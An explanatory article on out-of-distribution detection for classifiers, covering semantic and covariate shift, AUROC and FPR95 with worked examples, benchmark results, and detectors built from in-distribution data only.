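# Detecting semantic and covariate shift with only in-distribution training data

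## What is out-of-distribution data, and how does a detector flag it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input a label from a list fixed before training, even when no label fits. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier will still return a label such as "pizza", and the label alone does not show that it is wrong. The same failure is more serious in a self-driving car. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the system may mislabel an unfamiliar object or miss it entirely.

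A classifier can be highly confident when it mislabels an out-of-distribution input, so low confidence may not reveal the mistake. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs, one per label, into positive numbers that add up to one, which people then read as probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each raw output and divides by the total. Suppose that a food classifier, given a selfie, produces the raw outputs 4 for pizza, 1 for sushi and 0 for salad. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so pizza receives 54.6 out of 58.3, or about 94%. The softmax divides all of the probability among the food labels, even when none of them fits, and the exponential can turn a modest lead into near-certainty. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained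 to read handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% in its predictions when given random noise.

An OOD detector is an extra check on a system's inputs. When it flags an input, the system can discard the label, ask a person or, in a car, hand control back to the driver.

### Two kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same joint distribution P(X, Y) as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. P(X, Y) describes how often each input X occurs together with each label Y. An input that the model has never seen can still be ID, such as a new photograph taken with the same camera in the same streets as the training photographs.

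Read literally, the definition is too generous, since almost any two collections of data differ in some respect. Which differences count depends on the application. The literature sorts them into two broad kinds:

- **Semantic shift:** the inputs belong to classes absent from training. Li and colleagues' example is a kangaroo in front of a car whose training data held only the usual contents of city streets. The set of labels changes, and the inputs change with it, because new things generally look new.
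- **Covariate shift:** the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the case of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In symbols, p(x) changes while p(y|x) does not: a pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian. Weather and sensor noise have the same kind of effect.

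Semantic and covariate shift can occur together, as in an image of a kangaroo at night. Most detection research focuses on semantic shift, such as the kangaroo, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should also flag covariate shift, such as a pedestrian in the dark.

Being OOD is also different from being misclassified. The classifier may well label the night-time pedestrian correctly, and it will misclassify some ordinary inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign that belongs to the roads a car was built for but appears in so few training images that the model never learns it. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting wrong predictions and detecting inputs from outside the training distribution as two problems, though they tried the same method on both.

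### Score and threshold

A detector usually computes a numerical *score* for each input and flags the input as OOD if the score exceeds a *threshold*. In what follows, a higher score means a more suspicious input. A *false alarm* is an ID input that the detector flags as OOD, and a *miss* is an OOD input that it accepts as ID. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used a simple score, the negative of the classifier's highest softmax probability, so inputs with lower confidence are treated as more likely to be out-of-distribution. This can work even though the classifier gave noise 91% confidence, because a detector only needs to rank the inputs correctly, and genuine digits tended to receive even higher confidence than noise.

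In theory there is a best possible score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that it is the likelihood ratio

p_ood(x) / p_id(x),

which measures how much more common an input is among the OOD data than among the ID data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other score catches a larger share of OOD inputs at a given false-alarm rate. The ratio does not depend on what the classifier predicts or how costly its mistakes are. It does depend on the OOD distribution, which a developer who has only ID data cannot estimate.

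### A worked example

Suppose that a detector gives these scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, to 20 ID and 10 OOD inputs:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 ID | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 22, 25, 28, 31, 35, 40, 46, 58, 81 |
| 10 OOD | 11, 33, 44, 52, 63, 70, 77, 85, 90, 96 |

With the threshold at 50, the detector flags two ID inputs (58 and 81) and accepts three OOD inputs (11, 33 and 44). The false-alarm rate is 2/20, or 10%, and the miss rate is 3/10, or 30%. Other thresholds strike other bargains:

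| Flag scores above | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 30 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 50 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 58 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold varies. By hand, it is easier to count pairs. The 20 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs form 20 × 10 = 200 pairs. The OOD input at 11 scores higher than only 6 ID inputs, the one at 33 scores higher than 15, and the next two score higher than 17 and 18. The three at 63, 70 and 77 each score higher than 19, and the top three score higher than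 all 20. In total, 173 pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 173/200 = 0.865. A tie would count as half a pair. A detector that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

*FPR95* instead uses a single threshold, set to accept 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. Here, the lowest threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs is 58. At that threshold, the detector also accepts four of the ten OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%.

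A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a detector that adjusts a trained classifier's input and softmax to separate ID from OOD scores. They used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Against photographs of house numbers, ODIN's AUROC was 0.90, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images it missed 51% of the house numbers. Against a set of small object photographs, the AUROC was 0.99 and the miss rate about 4%. AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If the highest OOD score above were 9,600 instead of 96, the AUROC would still be 0.865. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated two detectors with perfect AUROC, one with a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and one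 with almost none. They argued that a practitioner should prefer the wide gap because a slightly misplaced threshold would do less harm.

Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 inputs are OOD and the threshold stays at 50. At the rates above, the detector catches 7 of the 10 and raises 99 false alarms among the other 990, so only about one flag in 15 is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned against relying on AUROC alone when one group is much larger than the other.

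### What a "false positive" means

The meaning of the false positive rate (FPR) varies because papers differ in which class they count as positive. Yang and colleagues, like many others, count ID as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that passes as ID, which is a miss. In papers that count OOD as positive, a false positive is a false alarm, meaning an ID input flagged as OOD.

The choice of convention can change the reported number. Under the second convention, the threshold is set so that the detector flags at least 95% of the OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it also flags. The worked example has ten OOD inputs, so the detector must flag all ten to reach 95%. This requires a threshold below 11, which also flags 14 of the 20 ID inputs. The same detector on the same data therefore has an FPR95 of 70% instead of 40%.

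*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) observes that papers cite one another while switching between the two versions of FPR95 without explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fixes the 95% on ID data, while *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) fixes it on the shifted data. The medical-imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) treats OOD as the positive class but still fixes the 95% on ID data. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), even links accepted OOD inputs to a propensity for "false alarms". Comparing two published FPR95 values therefore requires checking which data fixed the 95%. AUROC does not depend on this choice, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves the same pairs in the right order.

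### Near-OOD and far-OOD

A detector's performance depends heavily on what it has to reject. *Near-OOD* data closely resemble the ID data, while *far-OOD* data hardly resemble them at all. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) defines the two more exactly, with near-OOD data having only a semantic shift and far-OOD data also having an obvious change of style. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, similar small photographs from the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 are near-OOD, while handwritten digits and close-ups of textures are far-OOD.

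Out-of-distribution data is harder to detect when it resembles the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to tag parts of speech in newspaper text, then tried to distinguish other writing from it, word by word. The AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but 0.61, not far above chance, on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

The line between near-OOD and far-OOD data is partly a convention. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the standard benchmark for ImageNet, a photograph collection with a very broad range of classes, separates the two groups by how hard they are to detect, not strictly by similarity of meaning. Scores on the near-OOD group are therefore lower partly because of how the benchmark defines the group. Some OOD data is even harder to detect than near-OOD data. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution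 Detection?* (2025) proposes an "adjacent" test, in which ID and OOD inputs may show the same face with different expressions.

### Neighbouring problems

Researchers in several fields work on closely related tasks under other names. The table compares these tasks by what a system receives for training and what it must flag. It largely follows Yang and colleagues but adds one-class classification.

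| Task | Given for training | Must flag |
|---|---|---|
| One-class classification | Examples of one class, with few or no counter-examples | Anything outside that class |
| Anomaly detection | Normal examples, treated as one group; sometimes a few abnormal ones | Departures from normal, in kind or in appearance |
| Novelty detection | Examples of one or more known classes | New classes |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of several classes | New classes, while still classifying the known ones |
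| OOD detection | Labelled examples of several classes; sometimes known OOD examples too | Usually new classes, sometimes changed conditions, while still classifying the known ones |

Open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly the same problem, and much of the difference is in how researchers test their methods. Open-set researchers tend to split one dataset by class, for instance training on six of the ten digits and holding back the other four. OOD researchers more often treat one whole dataset as ID and others as OOD. Open-set researchers also discourage extra training data, which OOD researchers often allow. Outlier detection, another common term, differs more because it has no separate training stage and looks for unusual examples in a collection that is already complete.

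The names overlap in practice. Tax's 2001 thesis, *One-class classification*, is subtitled "Concept-learning in the absence of counter-examples". That phrase would also fit what Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck had called novelty detection some years earlier in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*.

Much of this older work grew out of industrial monitoring. Engineers monitoring helicopter gearboxes or nuclear plants had plenty of readings from normal operation but few or none from serious failures, which were too destructive or dangerous to cause just to collect data. Japkowicz and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, on examples of the known class alone. Such a network rebuilds familiar inputs much more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score.

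## Should a detector flag new classes, changed conditions, or both?

Suppose that a car's vision system learned to recognise cars and lorries from pictures taken in sunshine. What it meets on the road can differ from those pictures in its class, in its conditions, or in both:

| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | Car in sun: in-distribution | Car in snow: covariate shift |
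| **New class** | Deer in sun: semantic shift | Deer in snow: both shifts |

Almost everyone agrees that a detector should accept the car in sun and flag the deer in any weather, because the classifier has no correct label for a deer. The car in snow is the hard case. If the detector flags it, the driver has to take over whenever it snows, even if the classifier would have recognised every car. If the detector accepts it, nobody is warned that the system probably makes more mistakes in snow.

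### Competing definitions

Papers define the two shifts differently, so the formal definitions don't settle the question. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, define covariate shift as a change in P(X) alone and semantic shift as a change in both P(X) and P(Y), where P(Y) describes how common each class is. Read literally, a motorway with the usual vehicles but twice as many lorries would be a semantic shift. In practice, Averly and Chao mean new classes, and their semantic-shift data contain only classes that are not among the classifier's labels.

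Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define OOD data by class in *OpenOOD v1.5*, an enlarged version of the OpenOOD benchmark suite. Their OOD labels are all the labels outside the training set's list, so extra lorries no longer count as OOD. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) likewise defines semantic OOD data as data that belong to no known class. Zhang and colleagues also give a more general definition, under which a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has essentially none. If the training pictures contain no snow, a car in snow is OOD by the general definition but in-distribution by the label rule. Zhang and colleagues use the label rule in their tests.

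*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives a third definition. It first describes semantic shift as a change in P(C|X), where C is the class, while P(X) stays the same. The same pictures now have different correct labels, as if a regulator had moved pickup trucks from "car" to "lorry". No detector that sees only the pictures could detect this, since they still come from the training distribution. A deer doesn't fit this definition, because it changes P(X).

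Later in the same paper, Wang and colleagues use a definition that fits the deer much better. They divide a picture's attributes into semantic ones, which determine its class, and covariate ones, which can vary without changing it. A semantic shift changes the distribution of semantic attributes, such as antlers, and a covariate shift changes the distribution of covariate attributes, such as snow.

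*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) separates the shifts by image frequency instead. Low frequencies carry broad patches of light and colour, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. A semantic shift changes the low-frequency content but leaves its relation to the fine detail roughly intact, while a covariate shift does the reverse. A computer can check this distinction without labels, but the result can disagree with ordinary usage. For example, nightfall changes a picture's overall brightness, which is low-frequency content, so a car at night could count as a semantic shift.

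From here on, the two terms follow the label rule, so a car in snow is a covariate shift.

### Four settings

Averly and Chao compare several settings that researchers have used, each with its own idea of a correct answer. Four of them cover the main positions on the car in snow:

| Input | New classes only | Any shift | Full-spectrum | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in sun, labelled correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
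| Car in sun, labelled wrongly | Accept | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Car in snow, labelled correctly | Not tested | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Car in snow, labelled wrongly | Not tested | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Deer | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |

A good result in the new-classes-only setting, the usual one, says nothing about how the detector will behave in snow.

Under the any-shift setting, the detector should flag every car in snow. Wang and colleagues want this because a self-driving car trained in daytime will probably perform worse at night, even on familiar vehicles, so it needs a way to detect the change. They would still prefer a classifier that works well in the dark, and they treat detection as a safeguard for when it doesn't.

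By contrast, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that rejecting inputs because conditions have changed contradicts the main aim of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. In one of their benchmarks, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays collected in the Valencia region of Spain. The detector must then accept chest X-rays from two other sources, including Hannover Medical School, while rejecting bone X-rays and CT scans. A detector that flagged every image from a new hospital would be of little use for this task. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry picture of a dog something new.

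Yang, Zhou and Liu also propose a score for this setting, SEM, which tries to remove the conditions from the calculation. It assumes that a picture's features split into semantic features x_s and non-semantic features x_n, and that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_s)p(x_n). Dividing by p(x_n) then leaves only the semantic part:

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log [p(x) / p(x_n)].

The method estimates p(x) from the network's final features and p(x_n) from the averages and standard deviations of the first-layer features, which mostly reflect style. A car in snow should have a low p(x) and a low p(x_n), and the two should cancel. A deer in sun should have a low p(x) but an ordinary p(x_n), so its SEM value should be low, which marks it as suspicious.

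The independence assumption is strong. Deer may appear mostly at dusk, for example, and first-layer features can carry some information about the object as well as the light. Yang, Zhou and Liu report large gains on their own benchmarks, but SEM did badly when Wang and colleagues tested it on others. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, SEM's average AUROC across six OOD datasets was 0.74, against 0.93 for the softmax score of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Some of that gap could come from style changes that SEM is designed to ignore. But style changes can't explain the result on three tests that used held-out or closely related classes, where SEM averaged 0.42, worse than chance, and the softmax score stayed above 0.90.

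Averly and Chao propose the model-specific setting, in which a detector should flag an input x exactly when the deployed classifier f gets it wrong (f(x) ≠ y). A deer always meets this condition because its true label y is not on the classifier's list. A car in snow meets it only if f misclassifies the car.

Suppose a classifier recognises 70 of 100 cars in snow. A perfect any-shift detector flags all 100 and discards 70 correct labels. A perfect full-spectrum detector accepts all 100, including 30 with wrong labels. A perfect model-specific detector flags only the 30 that the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao point out that the other two settings are special cases of their model-specific setting. The any-shift rule is right if the classifier is perfect in sun and always wrong in snow, and the full-spectrum rule is right if it is perfect in both.

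For someone deploying one particular classifier, I expect the model-specific rule to be the most useful, but it has drawbacks. Whether a detector should accept a given picture can change whenever the developer retrains the classifier, so a detector's result does not carry over from one model to another. The rule also says to accept an input that the classifier labels correctly by luck. And it merges two problems that Hendrycks and Gimpel kept apart, which can hide the fact that a detector is good at catching ordinary mistakes but poor at catching new classes such as deer. Averly and Chao address this last problem by reporting the groups separately, and they find that no detector is best on all of them.

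### Separating the two shifts in tests

Labeling whole datasets as ID or OOD can also accidentally confuse new classes with changed conditions. For example, if CIFAR-10 is ID and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, is OOD, a detector is supposed to accept a dog from CIFAR-10 but flag a golden retriever from Tiny ImageNet, even though both are dogs.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted the pictures by content instead. They first moved whole classes, such as Chihuahua and Persian cat, to the ID side. Then they searched the remaining classes for pictures that happened to contain a known object. Of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test pictures, 1,207 turned out to belong with CIFAR-10. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared three published detectors on the old and new tests:

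| Detector | FPR95, old test | FPR95, new test | AUROC, old test | AUROC, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 0.998 | 0.888 |
| Energy score, which combines the raw outputs for all labels | 1.56% | 50.6% | 0.995 | 0.904 |
| MCD, which uses two classifiers trained to disagree on OOD examples | 0.01% | 68.6% | 0.999 | 0.889 |

The detectors seemed to have solved the old test, but on the new one each missed at least half of the OOD pictures at the usual threshold. Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the detectors had been responding to low-level differences between the collections and ignoring what the pictures showed.

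A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a detector perfectly identifies which collection a picture came from but uses no information about its content. The new test has 11,207 ID pictures. To accept 95% of them, or 10,647, the detector must accept all 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and 647 of the 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet, or 54%. Since it can't distinguish retrievers from teapots, it will also accept about 54% of the real OOD pictures, which is close to the rates for ODIN and the energy score.

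Moving the labels doesn't explain everything. The same hypothetical detector would have an AUROC of about 0.95, and all three real detectors scored lower. The images may also have differed between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues excluded a resized version of Tiny ImageNet, which the ODIN paper had introduced, because its images contained obvious artefacts that made detection trivial.

Wang and colleagues went further and built separate tests for the two shifts. All of them use classifiers trained on ordinary photographs:

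- For semantic shift, the detector had to flag classes missing from ImageNet's usual 1,000, or bird species missing from a set of bird photographs. In each case there was an easier group and a harder group.
- For covariate shift, it had to flag known classes under changed conditions. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to photographs. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other artistic versions of known classes. Waterbirds pastes known birds onto new backgrounds.

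A detector that based its score on a standard network's highest raw output had an AUROC of 0.68 on the distorted photographs and 0.87 on the artistic versions. On new ImageNet classes, its AUROC was 0.80 for the easier group and 0.75 for the harder one. It therefore separated paintings of known classes from the training data better than it separated ordinary photographs of new classes. The 0.87 is a good result in the any-shift setting but a serious fault in the full-spectrum setting, where the detector should have accepted the paintings.

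These tests treat each shift as present or absent, although both come in degrees. Snow, for example, can lightly dust a road or hide it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) introduces IS-OOD, a benchmark that divides ImageNet-21K images into subsets with different levels of semantic and covariate shift. Detectors did best when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift was small. GradNorm and RankFeat hardly responded to the level of semantic shift, which is a concern for detectors that are supposed to find new classes.

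The effect of covariate shift on the scores is less clear. On the ImageNet-21K pictures, a large covariate shift went with worse detection. But *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that many detectors did better as covariate shift increased on Syn-IS, a companion dataset. The Syn-IS result would make sense if changed conditions simply made every picture look stranger. The ImageNet-21K result suggests that they can also make a new object harder to tell from a known one, so a deer in snow may not be easier to flag than a deer in sun.

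### Results in the full-spectrum setting

OpenOOD v1.5 gives the clearest evidence of how detectors react to changed conditions, because it runs the same detectors in two tests. In the standard test, the known-class pictures are 45,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The full-spectrum test keeps these and adds pictures of known classes under changed conditions: 10,000 distorted pictures from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs. Both tests use the same OOD pictures, so any fall in AUROC must come from the added known-class pictures.

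For near-OOD data, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points out of 100. Zhang and colleagues give these figures, among others:

| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class | 0.74 | 0.61 |
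| MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The ranking also changed, with the softmax score going from the best of these four in the standard test to roughly tied for last in the full-spectrum test. MOS's performance dropped the least. The softmax score's performance also fell on far-OOD data, from 0.85 to 0.72.

An AUROC of 0.61 makes the result look better than it is, because it averages over all known-class pictures, including the ordinary ones, on which the softmax score still achieves 0.76. If about half of the known-class pictures show changed conditions, the AUROC for that half must be around 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The average of 0.76 and 0.46 is 0.61. Slightly more than half the time, the detector would rank a known object in changed conditions as more likely to be new than a new object in familiar conditions.

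The softmax score has no settings to tune. If a detector does have settings, OpenOOD can tune them on a small set of held-out OOD images, which a developer with only ID data would not have.

Training the classifier on altered pictures recovers part of the loss. AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training picture, raised the full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of SHE from 0.61 to 0.70, the best result Zhang and colleagues found, but raised that of the softmax score only from 0.61 to 0.63. Other kinds of training can help with one kind of shift but hurt with the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on known OOD examples, improved the detection of new classes but made the classifier worse at recognising known classes under changed conditions.

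The full-spectrum results are also a good argument for the model-specific setting. The classifier correctly labelled 76% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 54% of the known-class pictures in the full-spectrum test. A perfect full-spectrum detector would have accepted all of those known-class pictures, including the 46% that the classifier mislabelled. Some of the "false alarms" that lowered the AUROC must therefore have been pictures the classifier got wrong.

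The newer detectors look less impressive when judged by how well they catch a classifier's mistakes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) distinguishes new-class detection from failure detection, in which changed conditions matter because they can make the classifier fail. It finds that complex detectors that had seemed state-of-the-art do about as well as the softmax score at detecting failures, or worse. Averly and Chao likewise find that the softmax score often beats more advanced detectors at catching mistakes on known classes, in both familiar and changed conditions.

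Wang and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, though the differences are small. They define *outlier-aware accuracy* as the share of inputs that the system either accepts and labels correctly or flags when it would have labelled them wrongly. Averaged over thresholds, this was 0.661 for the softmax score and 0.655 for the energy score. The energy score was better at detecting covariate shift itself, with an average AUROC of 0.78 against 0.76. A plausible explanation is that softmax probabilities measure how close the known labels are to one another in score, which is a common cause of mistakes, whereas the raw outputs used by the energy score better reflect how familiar the whole picture is. An unfamiliar picture of a car may still be easy to label.

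### New classes that a classifier cannot see

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Semantic or Covariate?* that *post-hoc* detectors cannot detect some new classes. These detectors compute a score from a trained classifier without retraining it. Examples include detectors based on the softmax and energy scores.

The idea is that a classifier learns only the differences that separate its training classes. Suppose a simple classifier distinguishes cars from lorries using each object's length and furriness. On a length scale centred between the two classes, cars average −2 and lorries +2. Both have an average furriness of 0. Only length separates the classes, so training gives furriness no weight. Let the raw output for "car" be minus the length and that for "lorry" be the length.

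A typical car then gets raw outputs of 2 and −2, which the softmax turns into 98% for "car". A moose about as long as a car, with a length of −2 and a furriness of 5, gets the same outputs and the same 98%. No score computed from those outputs can separate moose from cars.

Long and colleagues state this in general terms. Let μ₁, …, μ_k be the average feature vectors of the k training classes. The *semantic space* is the set of directions that one can build from the differences between them:

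S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k}.

The remaining directions form the *covariate space*. In the example, the only difference is (−4, 0), so length is semantic and furriness is covariate. By their theorem, if two classes have the same average within S, the classifier's outputs for them have the same distribution, so a new class that matches a known class within S can't be detected from the outputs.

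Under this definition, the boundary between the two shifts depends on the training labels. If we add a class of dogs, with a length of −4 and a furriness of 5, the classifier now needs furriness to tell dogs from cars. The semantic space gains a second direction, so the moose no longer looks exactly like a car. With k classes there are at most k − 1 such directions, so a classifier with few classes can miss many of the ways inputs differ.

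The proof covers a simplified case in which each class forms a round Gaussian cloud of the same width, straight boundaries separate the classes, and the classifier is linear. It also requires two technical assumptions about the classifier's average predictions and weights. Long and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data that met these conditions, with four known classes and four measurements, two of them semantic. Three detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.52 when the new class differed only in the two non-semantic measurements, and between 0.73 and 0.80 when it differed in a semantic one.

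Long and colleagues then tried it on photographs with a deep network, which doesn't meet the conditions. ImageNet has 126 dog breeds. They trained one classifier to tell 100 of them apart, and another on the same 100 breeds merged into a single class, "dog", together with 99 classes of other things. They tested how well ten detectors separated the 26 remaining breeds from the 100 familiar ones. The AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 with the first classifier, but only from 0.48 to 0.52 with the second. The drop wasn't simply because the second classifier was a poor basis for detection, since the detectors reached 0.67 to 0.82 with it on new classes that were not dogs.

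The dog experiment shows convincingly that the labels affect what a detector can detect. It is weaker evidence that detectors miss inputs they should flag. If the label is "dog", a classifier that labels a beagle "dog" is right even if it was never trained on beagles, so the detector should accept the beagle in both the full-spectrum and model-specific settings. The moose is the dangerous case, because "car" is wrong, and the dog experiment contains nothing like it. The results on new classes other than dogs suggest that inputs like the moose, which the detector can't distinguish from a known class, are uncommon when a classifier is trained on 100 varied classes. Those results don't establish the same for a classifier with only two or three classes.

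Long and colleagues propose that benchmarks should include only "tractable" OOD classes, whose averages lie at least a minimum distance from every known class within the semantic space. Detectors would then not be marked down for missing classes that are impossible to detect, but a deployed car can't choose which new classes it meets, such as moose. Distance in the semantic space doesn't guarantee detection either. In the example above, a tram with a length of 6 is far from both cars and lorries. Its raw outputs are −6 and 6, so the classifier is more than 99.99% confident that it is a lorry, and its softmax score makes it look less suspicious than a real lorry. In Long and colleagues' artificial test, by contrast, the detectable class lay between two known classes, where a classifier is naturally unsure.

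The theorem covers detectors that read the classifier's outputs, so a developer who has only ID data could still check the measurements themselves. This check would catch the moose without needing a picture of one, because no car or lorry in the training data has a furriness anywhere near 5. It works only if the information about fur is still present in the data being checked, and the classifier's internal features may already have lost it. One of the ten detectors in the dog experiment, KNN, compares an input's internal features with those of stored training pictures and ignores the final outputs. Its AUROC still fell from 0.74 to 0.50 when the breeds were merged.

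## What does it mean to train a detector on in-distribution data only?

The furriness check that would catch the moose needs only pictures of cars and lorries. Under the *ID-only assumption*, the developer builds the whole detector from such ID data and uses OOD data only in the final test. A common reason for accepting this restriction, given in *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), is that the space of possible OOD images is too large to cover, so any OOD examples a developer picks are a biased sample. A detector fitted to deer, for example, might do badly on moose.

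### Five stages at which OOD data can enter

Papers that claim to need no OOD data often mean different things, because a developer could use it at any of five stages:

| Stage | What the developer does | How OOD data could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training the task model | Teaches a classifier to tell cars from lorries | Deer pictures, with an instruction to be unsure about them |
| 2. Training the detector | Fits whatever the score needs, such as the average car | A second classifier that learns to tell vehicles from deer |
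| 3. Tuning its settings | Chooses, for example, how many stored pictures to compare with | Keeping the value that catches the most deer |
| 4. Setting the threshold | Chooses the cut-off | Moving the cut-off until it catches 95% of the deer |
| 5. Testing | Measures false alarms and misses | Deer pictures, to count the misses |

Under the strict assumption, the developer can use OOD data only at stage 5. The threshold must therefore be set using ID data, for instance at the value where the detector accepts 95% of a held-out set of cars and lorries.

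Papers most easily depart from the strict version when they tune detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 21 post-hoc detectors and recommends such detectors partly because they need no prior exposure to OOD data. However, it tunes the detectors that have adjustable settings on a validation set containing both ID and OOD examples. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer with only ID data could not use the same procedure.

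Developers can also accidentally use test data in an earlier stage. If a developer tries ten detectors on the deer pictures and deploys the best one, they have used those pictures to choose the detector, so its test result is no longer a fair estimate of how it will perform on new animals.

### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

Many papers describe ID-only detection as unsupervised, but the word has at least three meanings in this field:

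- **No OOD labels.** Hsu and colleagues use "supervision" for a label that marks an example as ID or OOD. A detector can be unsupervised in this sense even if its classifier learned from 50,000 pictures with class labels.
- **No class labels on the ID data.** The developer knows that every training picture is normal but not which ones show cars and which show lorries. Anomaly detection usually works this way.
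- **An unlabelled mixture.** The developer has a collection that contains both ID and OOD examples, and nobody has marked which are which. Outlier detection starts from such a mixture and treats the majority as ID. Yang and colleagues give the example of cleaning a dataset before training.

Training on a mixture of ID and OOD examples breaks the ID-only assumption, because the OOD examples influence the result even without labels. ID data without class labels still meets the assumption, but a detector trained on it can't use any score that needs a classifier. A method's name doesn't reliably show which data it uses. For example, MCD, one of the detectors in the relabelled CIFAR-10 test, trains on OOD examples even though the paper that introduced it has "unsupervised" in its title.

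### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The best possible score is the ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), and ID data can help estimate only the denominator. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) concludes that, without OOD data for training, detection has to rely on the ID density p(x) alone. Most ID-only scores therefore measure how unusual an input would be among the ID data. They differ mainly in whether they use the classifier's outputs, its internal features, or the raw input.

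Let f_y(x) be the classifier's raw output for label y. With the sign chosen so that higher means more suspicious, Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score is

s(x) = −max_y [ e^{f_y(x)} / Σ_j e^{f_j(x)} ].

The *energy score*, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps only the denominator and takes its logarithm:

E(x) = −log Σ_j e^{f_j(x)}.

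The sum inside the logarithm gives the operation its usual name, log-sum-exp. Neither score needs any fitting once the classifier exists. The table works them out for three inputs to a classifier with three labels:

| Raw outputs | Highest softmax probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 5.02 | −5.02 |
| (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.51 | 2.68 | −2.68 |
| (3, −1, −2) | 0.98 | 3.02 | −3.02 |

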